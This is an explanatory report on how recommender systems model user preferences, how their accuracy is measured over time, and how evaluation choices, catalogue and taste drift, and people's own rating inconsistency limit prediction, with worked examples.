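# How well recommender systems predict preferences, and how preferences are formed

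## What a recommender's preference model is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (videos, songs, products, posts) for each user of a service. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of news, where a reader cannot search for an event she has not heard about.

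The preference model is the central part of any recommender system, and it estimates how a given person will respond to a given item. The field took shape in the 1990s. In 1992 researchers at Xerox PARC built Tapestry, an email filter that drew on other readers' opinions. Two years later the GroupLens system automated the idea for news by finding readers with similar ratings. Castells and Jannach (2023) recount this history in *Recommender Systems* and add that GroupLens's framing of the problem still dominates research and practice.

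### One evening on a video service

Suppose Ruth opens a video service at nine in the evening. The service has recorded that last week she finished two documentaries about mountaineering, gave up on a crime series after ten minutes, and gave a stand-up special a thumbs-up. It shows her a screen of suggestions before she types anything.

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the steps in between. Moderation filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts the catalogue, which may contain millions of items, to about 500 that Ruth might plausibly want, often using a smaller and rougher version of the main model. The full model predicts how she will respond to each of these, and the system sorts them by score. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole so that, for example, the top ten items are not all about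 Everest. The number of candidates differs between platforms. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the 2025 code of the social network X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts each time it assembles a feed.

Ruth picks a documentary about K2 and watches it to the end. The service then automatically plays a clip from a baking contest, which finishes while she is on the phone in another room. When she comes back, another baking clip is playing, and she watches it and five more. The service records that she finished one documentary and seven baking clips. When it next trains its model, the training data includes those eight entries, and the following evening baking appears higher on the screen, where Ruth is more likely to play it. This cycle, in which recommendations influence behaviour and the behaviour trains the next recommendations, is called a feedback loop.

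### What "preference" can mean

Ruth may prefer baking clips in some senses of the word but not in others. She prefers them in the sense that she chose them when she could have had something else, which is the sense closest to what the service records. A second sense is enjoyment, or how good the watching feels at the time or in memory, and a person can choose a thing without much enjoying it. A third is her judgement about what is best for herself, and she may think an hour's sleep would have been better for her than any of the clips. She may also wish that she did not want baking clips so much. Philosophers call a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire.

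The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that an observer cannot infer the other senses of preference from the first. *Recommended Selves* (Brown 2025) illustrates his argument with a smoker. Someone who sees a person light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown applies the same point to a user who skips one video in a feed and stays on the next for twelve seconds. The log entry is the same whether she likes such videos, found this one eye-catching but a waste of time, watched it in order to hate it, or stayed on it because her spouse started talking to her.

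There is some evidence that the senses of "preference" differ in practice as well as in principle. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 users of X about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them, and the users were also more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with. Engagement here means measured behaviour on a platform (clicks, watch time, shares and return visits).

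### Explicit and implicit feedback

Almost everything in Ruth's record is implicit feedback, which is behaviour from which engineers infer an interest. The exception is the thumbs-up, which is explicit feedback, a rating or statement that a person gives on purpose. Star ratings, taps on "not interested" and answers to survey questions are also explicit feedback. Specialists do not agree on the vocabulary. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), an essay on how social media platforms order their content, uses "preference" only for a user's answer to a question such as whether she wants to see more posts of this type.

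Early research used ratings. Castells and Jannach report that the focus has since moved to implicit feedback, such as viewing logs. A rating of one star out of five is clearly negative, but a viewing log normally records only what Ruth watched, and she may not have liked all of it. The missing entries are even harder to interpret, because they include both the operas she would hate and the operas she has never come across.

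*A Comparative Study of Matrix Factorization and Random Walk with Restart* (2017) describes the standard way engineers handle this. They convert each count of plays or clicks to 1 if it is above zero and 0 otherwise, and attach a confidence level to each entry because the data are noisy. A song Ruth has played forty times can then influence the model more than one she has played once. The confidence level reflects how strongly to treat an entry as a sign of interest, but doesn't identify which of the four senses of preference that interest belongs to.

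### How a model fills in the blanks

Formally, a recommender has a set of users, a set of items and a function that assigns a number to every pair of user and item. It recommends to each user the item with the highest number. Most of the technical work goes into learning that function from an incomplete table. Castells and Jannach give a small one, with ratings from 1 to 5:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
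|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | ? | ? |
| User 2 | | 4 | 3 | | 5 |
| User 3 | | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| User 4 | 4 | | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| User 5 | 3 | | 3 | 2 | |

The task is to predict how User 1 would rate items 4 and 5. User 2 agrees exactly with User 1 on the two items both have rated, and gave item 5 full marks. User 5 also agrees with User 1 on every item both have rated, but gave item 4 only a 2. So item 5 looks like the better suggestion. This method, called collaborative filtering, makes predictions from the pattern of many people's responses, with no information about what the items contain. GroupLens looked for neighbours in roughly this way.

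Matrix factorisation, which *Recommender Systems Notation* (2019) credits to a 2009 article by Koren, Bell and Volinsky, replaces the comparison of neighbours with something more compact. It gives every user a short list of numbers, a vector, and gives every item a vector of the same length. To predict a rating, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products (the dot product). A common version, laid out in *Learning Distributed Representations from Reviews for Collaborative Filtering* (2018), also has a term for the average of all ratings, one for users who rate high or low across the board, and one for items that everybody tends to like or dislike:

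predicted rating = overall average + user's bias + item's bias + (user vector · item vector)

Suppose Ruth has the vector (1.2, −0.4) and a film she has not seen has the vector (0.8, 0.5). The overall average rating is 3.5 and, for simplicity, her bias and the film's bias are both zero. The product of the first entries is 0.96 and the product of the second entries is −0.20, so the model predicts 3.5 + 0.96 − 0.20 = 4.26 stars.

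The vectors start as arbitrary small numbers, and training adjusts them until the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings is as small as the method can make it. Suppose Ruth watches the film and gives it a 3, which is 1.26 below the prediction. One correction by the usual procedure, with a step size of 0.1, moves her vector to about (1.10, −0.46) and the film's to about (0.65, 0.55), and the prediction for the pair falls to 3.96. Because the film's vector has moved too, Ruth's rating slightly changes the model's predictions for everyone else who might see the film.

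The entries sometimes correspond to recognisable tastes, such as adventure for the first and romance for the second, but nobody supplied these labels and the data do not determine them. For example, reversing the sign of the second entry in every user's vector and every item's vector leaves every prediction unchanged. Ruth's two numbers are whichever values best reproduce the recorded responses. Her vector has no separate entry for what she enjoys or what she would endorse on reflection, and these can affect the numbers only through her recorded behaviour.

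The same dot product can score implicit feedback, with a target of 1 or 0 instead of a star rating. Current systems mostly use larger neural networks, but learned representations of each person remain in use. AI Engineer's *Recommendation Systems* notes that in March 2025 Netflix engineers described a shared preference model that learns from viewing histories and content and serves several applications. Based on the August 2026 code, JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes X's retrieval model as combining a lasting representation of each viewer with the viewer's recent interactions.

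### From predictions to a ranking

A star rating is a single number. A social media feed has many responses to predict for each post, and the system must somehow turn them into one order. Thorburn and colleagues found the same basic solution at all the major news and social media platforms with public documentation, a weighted sum. Their simplified version, which Brown reproduces, has these illustrative weights:

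Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the probability that this user will like this post if the platform shows it to her, and dwell time is how long she will look at it. The last three terms estimate what sort of item the post is, regardless of who sees it.

Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts even if every prediction about Ruth stays the same. In this example, both posts have equal dwell time and no penalties, and the weights are 1 for a like, 3 for a comment and 10 for a share. A friend's holiday photograph has a 30% chance of a like from Ruth, a 2% chance of a comment and a 1% chance of a share, so it scores 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.46. An angry post about parking charges has chances of 5%, 10% and 3%, so it scores 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.65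 and ranks first. If the weight on comments falls to 1 and the weight on shares to 5, the photograph scores 0.37 and the angry post 0.30, so the photograph ranks first.

The weights set how much each kind of response counts relative to the others, and more accurate predictions cannot determine what those weights should be. According to *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), employees usually choose them using A/B tests (which show different versions to different groups of users), user surveys and their own judgement. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) criticises some platforms for favouring clicks and likes over stronger signals of long-term value to the user, a choice that suits companies that depend on advertising. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) presents a more principled method, which learns from data how strongly each behaviour indicates that a user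 values an item. It can rank a retweet above a reply and a reply above a click. The designers must first specify an "anchor" variable that ties the estimates to value, so they still have to judge what counts as value.

X has published the actual weights its recommender uses, which is rare. In the weights it released in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, according to Bekavac and Mayer. The company published its ranking parameters again in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. In that code, JOPR found about sixty separate predictions for each post, with a reply weighted ten times as much as a like. The weights keep changing. According to Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update*, one user's running commentary on the code, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August to 55.72 by late 2026.

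These weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. They also correct for rarity. JOPR explains that reports are far less common than likes, so a report needs a very large weight to affect the score at all. A ratio of 27 or 10 therefore reflects both a judgement about the actions' value and an adjustment for how rare they are, and an outsider cannot easily separate the two.

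### Who is exploring

A system that always showed the highest-scoring items would learn little about the rest. Engineers call it exploitation when a system picks what it already expects to do well, and exploration when it picks something uncertain to learn how it does. JOPR describes an example of exploration in X's code, a rule that can raise the score of one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to about the level of the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. An optional version, switched off by default, chooses the post with a multi-armed bandit, a method named after slot machines that favours options that might turn out well and have had few trials. In both versions, what the system learns goes into the model.

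People explore too, and learn about themselves by doing so. Ruth might put on a Bulgarian choir to find out whether she likes it. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who noticed that Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. The suggestions made her wonder about her sexuality, but she had to work out for herself that she was bisexual.

Either the system or the user can explore without the other. If X places an unknown author sixteenth in Ruth's feed and she scrolls past without looking, the system has run a small experiment, but Ruth has tried nothing. If the model predicts with near certainty, from the records of people like her, that she will love the choir, recommending it is pure exploitation for the system, even though the music is entirely new to Ruth.

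Suppose that a month later she watches baking videos most nights, and the model predicts this almost without error. She may always have had a taste for baking that the service helped her discover. Thirty evenings of clips may have given her a taste she didn't have before. Or she may like baking no more than she did and simply play whatever is at the top of the screen. The model would be right in all three cases, so its accuracy alone can't show which one is true. Castells and Jannach observe that collaborative and content-based methods assume people's tastes persist over time, and also that recommendation often aims to change what people do by making them aware of better choices. If recommendations help to form the preferences that the model then predicts, it is unclear what an accurate prediction shows about the person.

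## How accurate the predictions are, and for how long

Engineers usually test a preference model by hiding some of a service's records of user behaviour, training the model on the rest, and checking how well it predicts the hidden records. The result, called offline accuracy, depends heavily on which records they hide and how they score the predictions.

### Measuring accuracy

The standard measure for star ratings is root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual values of the hidden ratings. If the service hides three of Ruth's ratings and the model misses them by 1.26, 0.5 and 0.2 stars, the squares are 1.59, 0.25 and 0.04. Their average is 0.63, so the RMSE is 0.79 stars. This is higher than the plain average of the three misses, 0.65, because squaring makes the large miss count for more.

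Where there are no ratings, engineers hide an item that Ruth chose, let the model rank the catalogue for her, and look for the hidden item in the ranking. Hit rate at k (HR@k) is the share of such tests in which the hidden item comes among the first k. NDCG at k, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, also depends on how high it comes. With one hidden item the formula is:

NDCG@k = 1 / log₂(rank + 1) if the rank is k or better, and 0 otherwise

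| Rank of the hidden item | HR@10 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

Four tests with these four outcomes would give an average HR@10 of 0.75 and an average NDCG@10 of 0.45.

### From the Netflix Prize to the next item

In October 2006 Netflix released about 100 million ratings from some 480,000 subscribers. It offered a million dollars to the first team to predict ratings with a root mean squared error (RMSE) at least 10% lower than that of its own system, Cinematch. Reaching that target took almost three years. The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, had an RMSE of 0.8567 stars on the hidden test ratings, compared with 0.9525 for Cinematch, an improvement of 10.06%.

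After three years of competition, the typical error was still close to 0.9 stars on a five-star scale, partly because raters do not always give the same film the same score twice. RMSE also averages over every hidden rating, including those of films that would never appear near the top of anyone's recommendations. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) recall in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that two leading researchers, Konstan and Riedl, were already warning around 2011 that small reductions in error would do little for users. Research has since moved from predicting ratings to producing short lists of recommendations.

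The field has also moved towards models that use the order of events. Basic matrix factorisation ignores the order of Ruth's history, while a sequential model reads it in time order and estimates what she will choose next, much as a language model estimates the next word. During training, the model predicts the next item at every point in the history, and each error adjusts it slightly.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes HSTU, Meta's influential version. Its input alternates between items and actions: K2 documentary, watched to the end, crime series, abandoned. To find candidates, the model predicts the next item that Ruth will respond well to. To rank a candidate, engineers add it to the end of her history and the model predicts her action. Such systems are called generative recommenders. The largest that Meta deployed had 1.5 trillion parameters.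 Accuracy kept rising with computing power, and the line that Zhai and colleagues fitted to their results implies that each tenfold increase in training computation adds about 4.5 percentage points to HR@100.

### How high the scores are

Absolute scores vary widely between datasets. The table shows scores for Meta's larger HSTU model on films and books, and for two models that *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) tested on the Amazon reviews of about 99,000 people. UniSRec, an older model, uses text descriptions of the products. The paper's own model, also called MEMOIR, adds a language model that encodes each month of a person's history separately.

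| Model and data | Items ranked | HR@10 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSTU, MovieLens films | whole catalogue | 0.357 | 0.211 |
| HSTU, Amazon books | whole catalogue | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| UniSRec, Amazon electronics and clothing | 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.064 |
| MEMOIR, Amazon electronics and clothing | 1,000 | 0.108 | 0.064 |

In Bae's test, each model ranked the hidden product against 999 others drawn from the catalogue. The two models put it in the top ten 11% to 12% of the time, compared with 1% for a random order. These figures would be lower if the models had to rank the whole catalogue, as in Meta's test.

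The film score looks much better, but much of that may be due to how people use MovieLens, a website where they rate films they have already seen. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) measured the time between consecutive events in eight popular datasets. In the MovieLens dataset in the table, the median gap was 11 seconds, which is too short to watch a film. The "next item" is usually the next film that somebody rated in the same sitting, and predicting that is a different task from predicting what they will want to watch tomorrow.

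Meta's production data comes closer to real use. The older model's top 100 candidates included the hidden item 29.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for HSTU. With 500 candidates, the rates were 55.5% and 62.4%. These figures cover only the candidate stage, and even a list of 500 often lacked the item the user went on to choose.

### Training on the future

A fair test of prediction would use only what was known at the time, but many published tests also use later data. In *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 517 papers from 2001 to 2024, which contained 1,497 pairings of a paper with a dataset. In 57% of these pairings, the researchers hid items at random, regardless of date, and had the system predict them. In another 14.5%, they hid each person's most recent item, a method called temporal leave-one-out. Only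 12.3% used other splits by time, and some of those did not have the same cutoff date for everyone.

Leave-one-out respects the order of events within each person's history, but not between people. Suppose the last thing Ruth watched before leaving the service in 2021 was an obscure climbing film, which became popular with fans of mountaineering documentaries in 2022. Their 2022 viewing is in the training data, so the model has already learned the link between the film and those documentaries when it "predicts" what Ruth watched in 2021. Researchers call this temporal leakage. *SplitLight* (2026), which presents a tool for checking datasets, found leakage affecting 89% of the hidden items in a leave-one-out split of Diginetica, a shopping dataset.

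A global temporal split avoids this problem by setting one cutoff date for all users and training only on earlier data. It is still uncommon in research on sequential models. Gusak and colleagues found that 77.3% of 75 recent conference papers used leave-one-out and 16% used a global split.

To measure how much the choice of split matters, Gusak and colleagues also trained 320 versions of three well-known models and compared how they ranked on different tests. The reference was a global split in which the model predicts every later item in turn. The leave-one-out ranking on NDCG@10 had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.71 with this reference, against 0.83 for a global split that tests only each person's last item. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.71 means that about 85% of pairs of versions come out in the same order on both tests. When only the best version of each model was compared,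 leave-one-out gave nearly the same order as the reference. So leakage seems to distort fine comparisons more than broad ones. The reference is itself an offline test, though, and its agreement with live users is an assumption.

### Choices people never had

Even without leakage, Ruth's recorded choices are limited to what she happened to encounter, much of which the old recommender showed her. No choice of dates can fix this. Suppose one model ranks the Bulgarian choir first for her and the hidden baking clip eleventh. It scores zero at k = 10, even if she would have loved the choir. Another model that copies the old system and ranks the clip first gets the maximum score.

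Said and colleagues regard this as the central weakness of evaluation on recorded data, because it rewards models for finding what users had already found. Off-policy evaluation partly corrects for this by adjusting for how likely the old system was to show each item. If the system rarely showed choirs, the few recorded responses to choirs count for more. But the method cannot score a good suggestion that the user never received. Said and colleagues see more promise in asking users or experts directly about items outside the record, though they doubt this will be easy on a large scale.

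### What happens with live users

Companies can avoid part of this problem with online A/B tests, which show people the new model's suggestions. Improvements measured offline do not always carry over to these tests. *GEMs* (2026), which presents a model for very long viewing histories, warns of this and reports its own online result, a 0.17% increase in total time on Kuaishou Lite, a Chinese short-video app.

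Recent changes to recommenders on short-video apps have mostly produced small increases in the time people spend on them. *PROMISE* (2026) reports that total time in the app rose by 0.12% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.20%) in a week-long test on Kuaishou with about 20 million users in each group. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) found a rise of 0.37% in time per device on Kwai in Brazil. *TGR* (2026) reports somewhat larger increases in average watch time on two Tencent services, 1.22% and 1.14%. On a music service, *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) found that a larger model with a longer listening history raised total listening time by 2.26% and the chance of a "like" by 6.37%.

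These percentages depend on what the new model replaces. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a test on the shopping site 1688 in September and October 2026. The paper's model raised the value of sales by 25.3% over a traditional recommender, but by only 3.4% over the site's existing generative recommender. Meta's main engagement measure likewise rose by 12.4% when HSTU replaced an older kind of model for ranking. A gain of 0.1% on Kuaishou is small partly because the system it improves on is already highly tuned.

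The percentages measure time, sales and clicks, which can rise for reasons other than more accurate predictions. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a generative recommender that Kuaishou compared with its existing multi-stage system. On its own, the new model changed time in the app by 0.01% on the main app and 0.06% on the Lite version, both below the 0.1% that the company treats as significant. When the engineers added a reward model to choose among the generated suggestions by expected reward, the gains rose to 0.54% and 1.24%.

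The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor that increased engagement on both apps, while views of "cold-start" videos, new ones with few or no recorded responses, fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. A recommender can apparently hold people's attention better while showing them far less of what it has the least data on. The later version on Kwai has a separate component for new videos, and its cold-start measure rose by 2.09%.

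### A model left alone for three years

All these tests measure a model soon after training. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), by researchers at Spotify, examines what happens later. They used listening records from a sample of about 10,000 users, spanning 2015 to 2025 and covering some 10 million tracks and podcasts. Each event in a record includes the item, how playback began (from a playlist or a search, for example) and why it ended, such as a skip. The researchers split the histories into stretches of 100 events, trained an HSTU model on everything before 1 January 2022, and tested it on later listening without retraining.

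| Time after the cutoff | NDCG@10 | HR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial test | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 week | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 1 month | 0.919 | 0.943 |
| 1 year | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| 3 years | 0.691 | 0.630 |

Relative to the initial test, the model's NDCG@10 fell by 3% in a week, 8% in a month, 12% in a year and 31% in three years. About two-thirds of the first year's loss had appeared within a month. The study's companion tests cover everything "up to" a given date. If these figures do too, they are averages over the whole period, and accuracy at the end of the third year was below 69.1% of its initial level.

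The researchers did not publish the absolute scores, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.28 would look the same in this table as a fall from 0.10 to 0.07. But the first model would still be far more useful after three years than the second was at the start.

One of the companion tests suggests that much of what a model learns is short-lived. Over the following week, a version trained on a random fifth of the data from before 2022 had an NDCG@10 17% below that of the model trained on all of it. Over the following year, the gap was only 4%, so most of the advantage from the extra data had faded.

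### What had changed

At least three things were changing at once, so the table does not measure how fast people's tastes change.

Predictions can become less accurate over time because listeners' tastes change. The study mentions people who take up new activities or develop a liking for a new genre. The catalogue also changes. An album released in March 2022 was not in the training data, so the model had no information about who might play it. If Ruth's favourite folk singer made that album and she played it all spring, the model would fail to predict those plays, even though her taste had not changed. Context changes too. Someone who starts commuting may play more podcasts in the morning, and in December many people play Christmas songs that they avoid for the rest of the year. Spotify's own recommendations may also have changed what people listened to.

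The study names taste, catalogue and context as possible causes of drift, but does not estimate how much each contributed. Limiting a test to tracks released before 2022 would remove the effect of new items. Comparing each listener's choices at the same time of day and in the same month of different years would reduce the effect of context. Without such tests, the 31% is an estimate of how fast the model went out of date, and it is unknown how much of that was due to changed preferences.

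*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by having too few records from errors caused by changes in the world since the records were made. The distinction matters to engineers because more of the same data helps only with the first kind. A model with plenty of old records can still make errors of the second kind, because all of those records may be out of date.

### Are changeable people harder to predict?

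If changing tastes were the main obstacle, predictions should be worse for people whose behaviour changes most. Bae tested this on the Amazon data. He gave each person a drift score, which averaged how much the product categories changed from one active month to the next, how much the person's average rating varied, and what share of the products were new to that person. He then compared the quarter of users with the highest scores, the middle half and the lowest quarter. SASRec, in the table below, is a sequential model that represents products only by their identification numbers.

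| HR@10 | SASRec | UniSRec | MEMOIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| High drift | 0.102 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Medium drift | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.097 |
| Low drift | 0.080 | 0.129 | 0.124 |

SASRec did best on the people who changed most. The two models that use text did best on the people who changed least and worst on those in between. In these results, people who changed more were not consistently harder to predict.

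The drift score may also have little to do with taste. The median user reviewed only new products in every active month, as one would expect of people buying electronics and clothes. Someone who buys a laptop, then headphones for it, then a winter coat gets a high score even if her tastes haven't changed. Building drift into the model also improved its predictions only slightly. When Bae removed the division into months, which was the point of MEMOIR's design, NDCG@10 fell by only 1.6%.

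### Keeping the model up to date

The usual way to keep a model up to date is to retrain it. A sequential model can use Ruth's latest plays without retraining, because they are part of its input, but what it has learned about which items tend to follow which stays fixed until it is retrained.

Retraining on all the new data takes a lot of compute, so the Spotify researchers tested how much a model would improve if they updated it every six months with only a fifth of that data. They measured how much each method closed the gap in NDCG@50 between a model that was never retrained and one retrained on all the new data.

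| Choice of new data (20%) | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 38% | 42% |
| Histories the model represents as most and least like recent ones | 55% | 61% |
| Histories that would change the model in the same way as recent ones | 72% | 78% |

For each listening history, the last method calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to predict the final item better. It favours histories whose changes resemble those for 100 histories from the latest month, and it penalises near-duplicates. Selecting data this way takes about three times as much computation as the method in the second row.

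The 78% is measured against a fully retrained model, not against the accuracy in January 2022 or the size of the original decline. Full retraining may itself have ended below or above the January 2022 score. The result does show that much of the lost accuracy could be recovered from recent behaviour, so whatever had changed had not made the listeners unpredictable.

### More than one snapshot

Accuracy depends on the age of the model, so a score from a single test period can be misleading even without leakage. Test periods differ widely. *Yambda-5B* (2025), a large dataset of music listening, includes a one-day test that starts 30 minutes after the training data ends, which approximates a service that updates its model daily. In a leave-one-out test on the MovieLens data, the hidden items span nearly 20 years.

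Ng, Khoo and Sun (2026) add in *RecNextEval* that even with a global cutoff, the result may depend on the date chosen. Their software runs a series of tests rather than one. A model might receive the data for January and February, predict the choices people made in March, then update on the March data and predict April. In a demonstration with three simple methods on MovieLens, the scores rose and fell over seven such periods. Methods that just recommended popular films stayed competitive.

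A series of tests can also show whether a model forgets. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, trained one model on readers' five-star book reviews from 2013 and a second on reviews from both 2013 and 2014, and tested both on each year. They defined two quantities from the hit rates at 20:

Plasticity = (second model's score on 2014) − (first model's score on 2014)

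Stability = 1 − (first model's score on 2013 − second model's score on 2013)

| Method | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours (readers with similar histories) | 1.038 | 0.180 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.989 | 0.283 |
| Neural network | 1.008 | 0.276 |

Retraining raised the hit rate on 2014 data by 28 percentage points for matrix factorisation and by 18 for the neighbour method. But matrix factorisation was the only method that got worse on 2013 data, by about one point. Lavoura and colleagues speculate that a neighbour method keeps every record, whereas the other two methods compress the records into a limited set of numbers, where new patterns can overwrite old ones.

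These are preliminary results from one sample of 1,488 readers, and the test has some leakage of its own, because the second model has data from 2014 when it predicts choices from 2013. The change between the years was also largely artificial. Lavoura and colleagues gave half of the books in the 2014 data new identification numbers, so that the models would treat them as new and have something to adapt to. This imitates a new catalogue but not a change in readers' tastes, so a method could score well on plasticity here and still adapt slowly when a reader loses interest in crime novels.

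## How people's own inconsistency limits prediction

People do not respond to the same thing in the same way every time, so even a model trained on the latest data makes errors that retraining cannot remove. Suppose Ruth rates one film on ten different evenings without remembering her earlier ratings. She gives it 4 stars on nine evenings and 2 stars on the tenth, when she has a headache. No single prediction can match all ten ratings. Researchers use the term "magic barrier" for the lowest expected error that any predictor could achieve given such inconsistency.

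### The magic barrier

For one person and one film, the expected squared error of a prediction has two parts:

expected squared error = variance of the ratings + (average rating − prediction)²

The variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their average, and the predictor cannot change it. The second part is zero when the prediction equals the average rating, which for Ruth is 3.8. That prediction is 0.2 too low on nine evenings and 1.8 too high on one, so the average squared error is (9 × 0.04 + 3.24) / 10 = 0.36. This is the variance of her ratings, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.6 stars.

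A prediction of 4 would be exactly right on nine evenings, but its RMSE would be slightly higher, at 0.63. If engineers measured the average absolute error instead, 4 would be the better prediction. Each measure of accuracy therefore has its own barrier.

Over many people and films, the lowest RMSE that an ideal predictor can expect is approximately:

magic barrier = √(average variance of repeated ratings)

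If every pair of person and film had a standard deviation of 0.6, the barrier would be 0.6 stars. The formula averages the variances, not the standard deviations, so a few very erratic raters can raise the barrier considerably. If half the pairs had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the other half 1.0, the average standard deviation would still be 0.6, but the average variance would be (0.04 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.52 and the barrier would be its square root, 0.72 stars.

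### Asking people to rate again

Researchers estimate how much a person's ratings vary by asking people to rate the same things more than once. Will Hill and colleagues reported in 1995 that people's repeated ratings differ. In 2009 Xavier Amatriain and colleagues asked people to rate the same films on three occasions, in varying orders. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* that recommendations became considerably more accurate once Amatriain's team had used the differences between ratings to remove noise. In 2012 Alan Said and colleagues derived the formula for the barrier, the limit that this inconsistency places on prediction accuracy.

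For *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017), Jasberg and Sizov recruited 67 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to watch and rate trailers for popular films and television shows. Each person rated five of the trailers five times, apparently in one sitting, with other trailers in between to make the earlier ratings harder to remember. In 213 of the 335 cases, the person did not give the trailer the same rating every time. The share of participants who rated a trailer inconsistently ranged from half to 90%, depending on the trailer.

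Jasberg and Sizov estimated the barrier at 0.733 stars, but they used only the 213 pairs in which the ratings varied. Including the other 122 pairs, which have zero variance, would lower the estimate to about 0.58 stars.

The two researchers also made the large assumption that Netflix subscribers were about as inconsistent as their participants, which gave a barrier of 0.669 for the Netflix Prize. The winning RMSE was 0.8567, so by this estimate the winners could still have reduced their error by about a fifth. The true barrier may be higher, because ratings from a single sitting leave out changes of mood from week to week, and some participants probably remembered their earlier ratings.

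But some of the measured inconsistency may come from fatigue. *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) describes a second experiment, in which 110 people rated photographs of European landmarks five times. The average ratings shifted after the first round and were stable from the second to the fourth. In the fifth, the ratings became significantly more scattered, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. The trailer experiment also had five rounds, so fatigue may have affected it too. The researchers' simulations suggest that to estimate the spread of an RMSE score precisely, each person would have to rate each item 1,000 to 2,000 times, which is impractical.

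### Would a rerun have changed the Netflix Prize?

Every team's RMSE in the Netflix Prize would have been slightly different if subscribers had rated the same films again. In *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (2017), Jasberg and Sizov estimated that each score would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.0006 stars. The large test set kept this variation small, but the gaps between the teams were also small. The third team was 0.0015 stars behind the first, which implies a 4% chance that a rerun would reverse their order. The chance was 24% for third and fourth place, and between 41% and 50% for any two teams in places nine to twelve. Jasberg and Sizov conclude that a place in the top ten may have been due to luck.

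These percentages are probably too high. The formula treats the teams' scores as independent, but all the teams were predicting the same ratings. If subscribers happened to be more erratic the second time, every team's score would get worse, and the order might hardly change. Chance is most likely to have decided the order where the scores were nearly identical, as with the top two teams, which had the same RMSE to four decimal places.

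### Playing a song again

People are inconsistent in their behaviour as well as in their ratings. Music services can observe this because listeners often choose to replay songs. Recommenders that learn from implicit feedback usually treat each extra play as stronger evidence of interest. Sguerra and colleagues tested this assumption on about 11 million interactions between 40,600 users and 12,500 tracks on the streaming service Deezer, from 2022 and 2023. They excluded songs that a user had already played in the first half of 2022, to follow each song from that user's early plays.

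The researchers counted at least 30 seconds of listening as a play and anything shorter as a skip. They estimated how likely a listener was to play a song the next time it came on, given how many times the listener had already played it. For each estimate, they added five imaginary plays and five imaginary skips to the real ones. With 600 real plays and 400 real skips, for example, the estimate is 605 / 1,010, or 59.9%.

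After the first play, the chance rose with each further play up to about the tenth and then fell. Sguerra and colleagues attribute the rise to growing familiarity and the fall to satiation.

They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in these figures. The first is variation in the behaviour itself, which is greatest when a play and a skip are equally likely, and which more data can't reduce. The second comes from having too little data. Few listeners ever play a song fifty times, so the estimates for high play counts are less precise. Both kinds can increase as plays accumulate beyond the peak.

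Suppose Ruth has played one folk song ten times and another forty times. A model that weights songs by play count gives the second four times as much weight, although she may be growing tired of it. If she has played a song only twice, she may dislike it or may just be getting to know it. Play counts also leave out timing, so forty plays last spring may not predict what she wants now. In the Deezer data, people were especially likely to play a song through if they had just finished it, as when they have it on a loop, or if they had last played it about 24 hours earlier.

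The curve is an average over many listeners, so it doesn't show that any particular person tires of a song after ten plays. The people who reach forty plays are also few and unusual. Some of them may never tire of the song, and for them a high play count is a sign of a strong preference.

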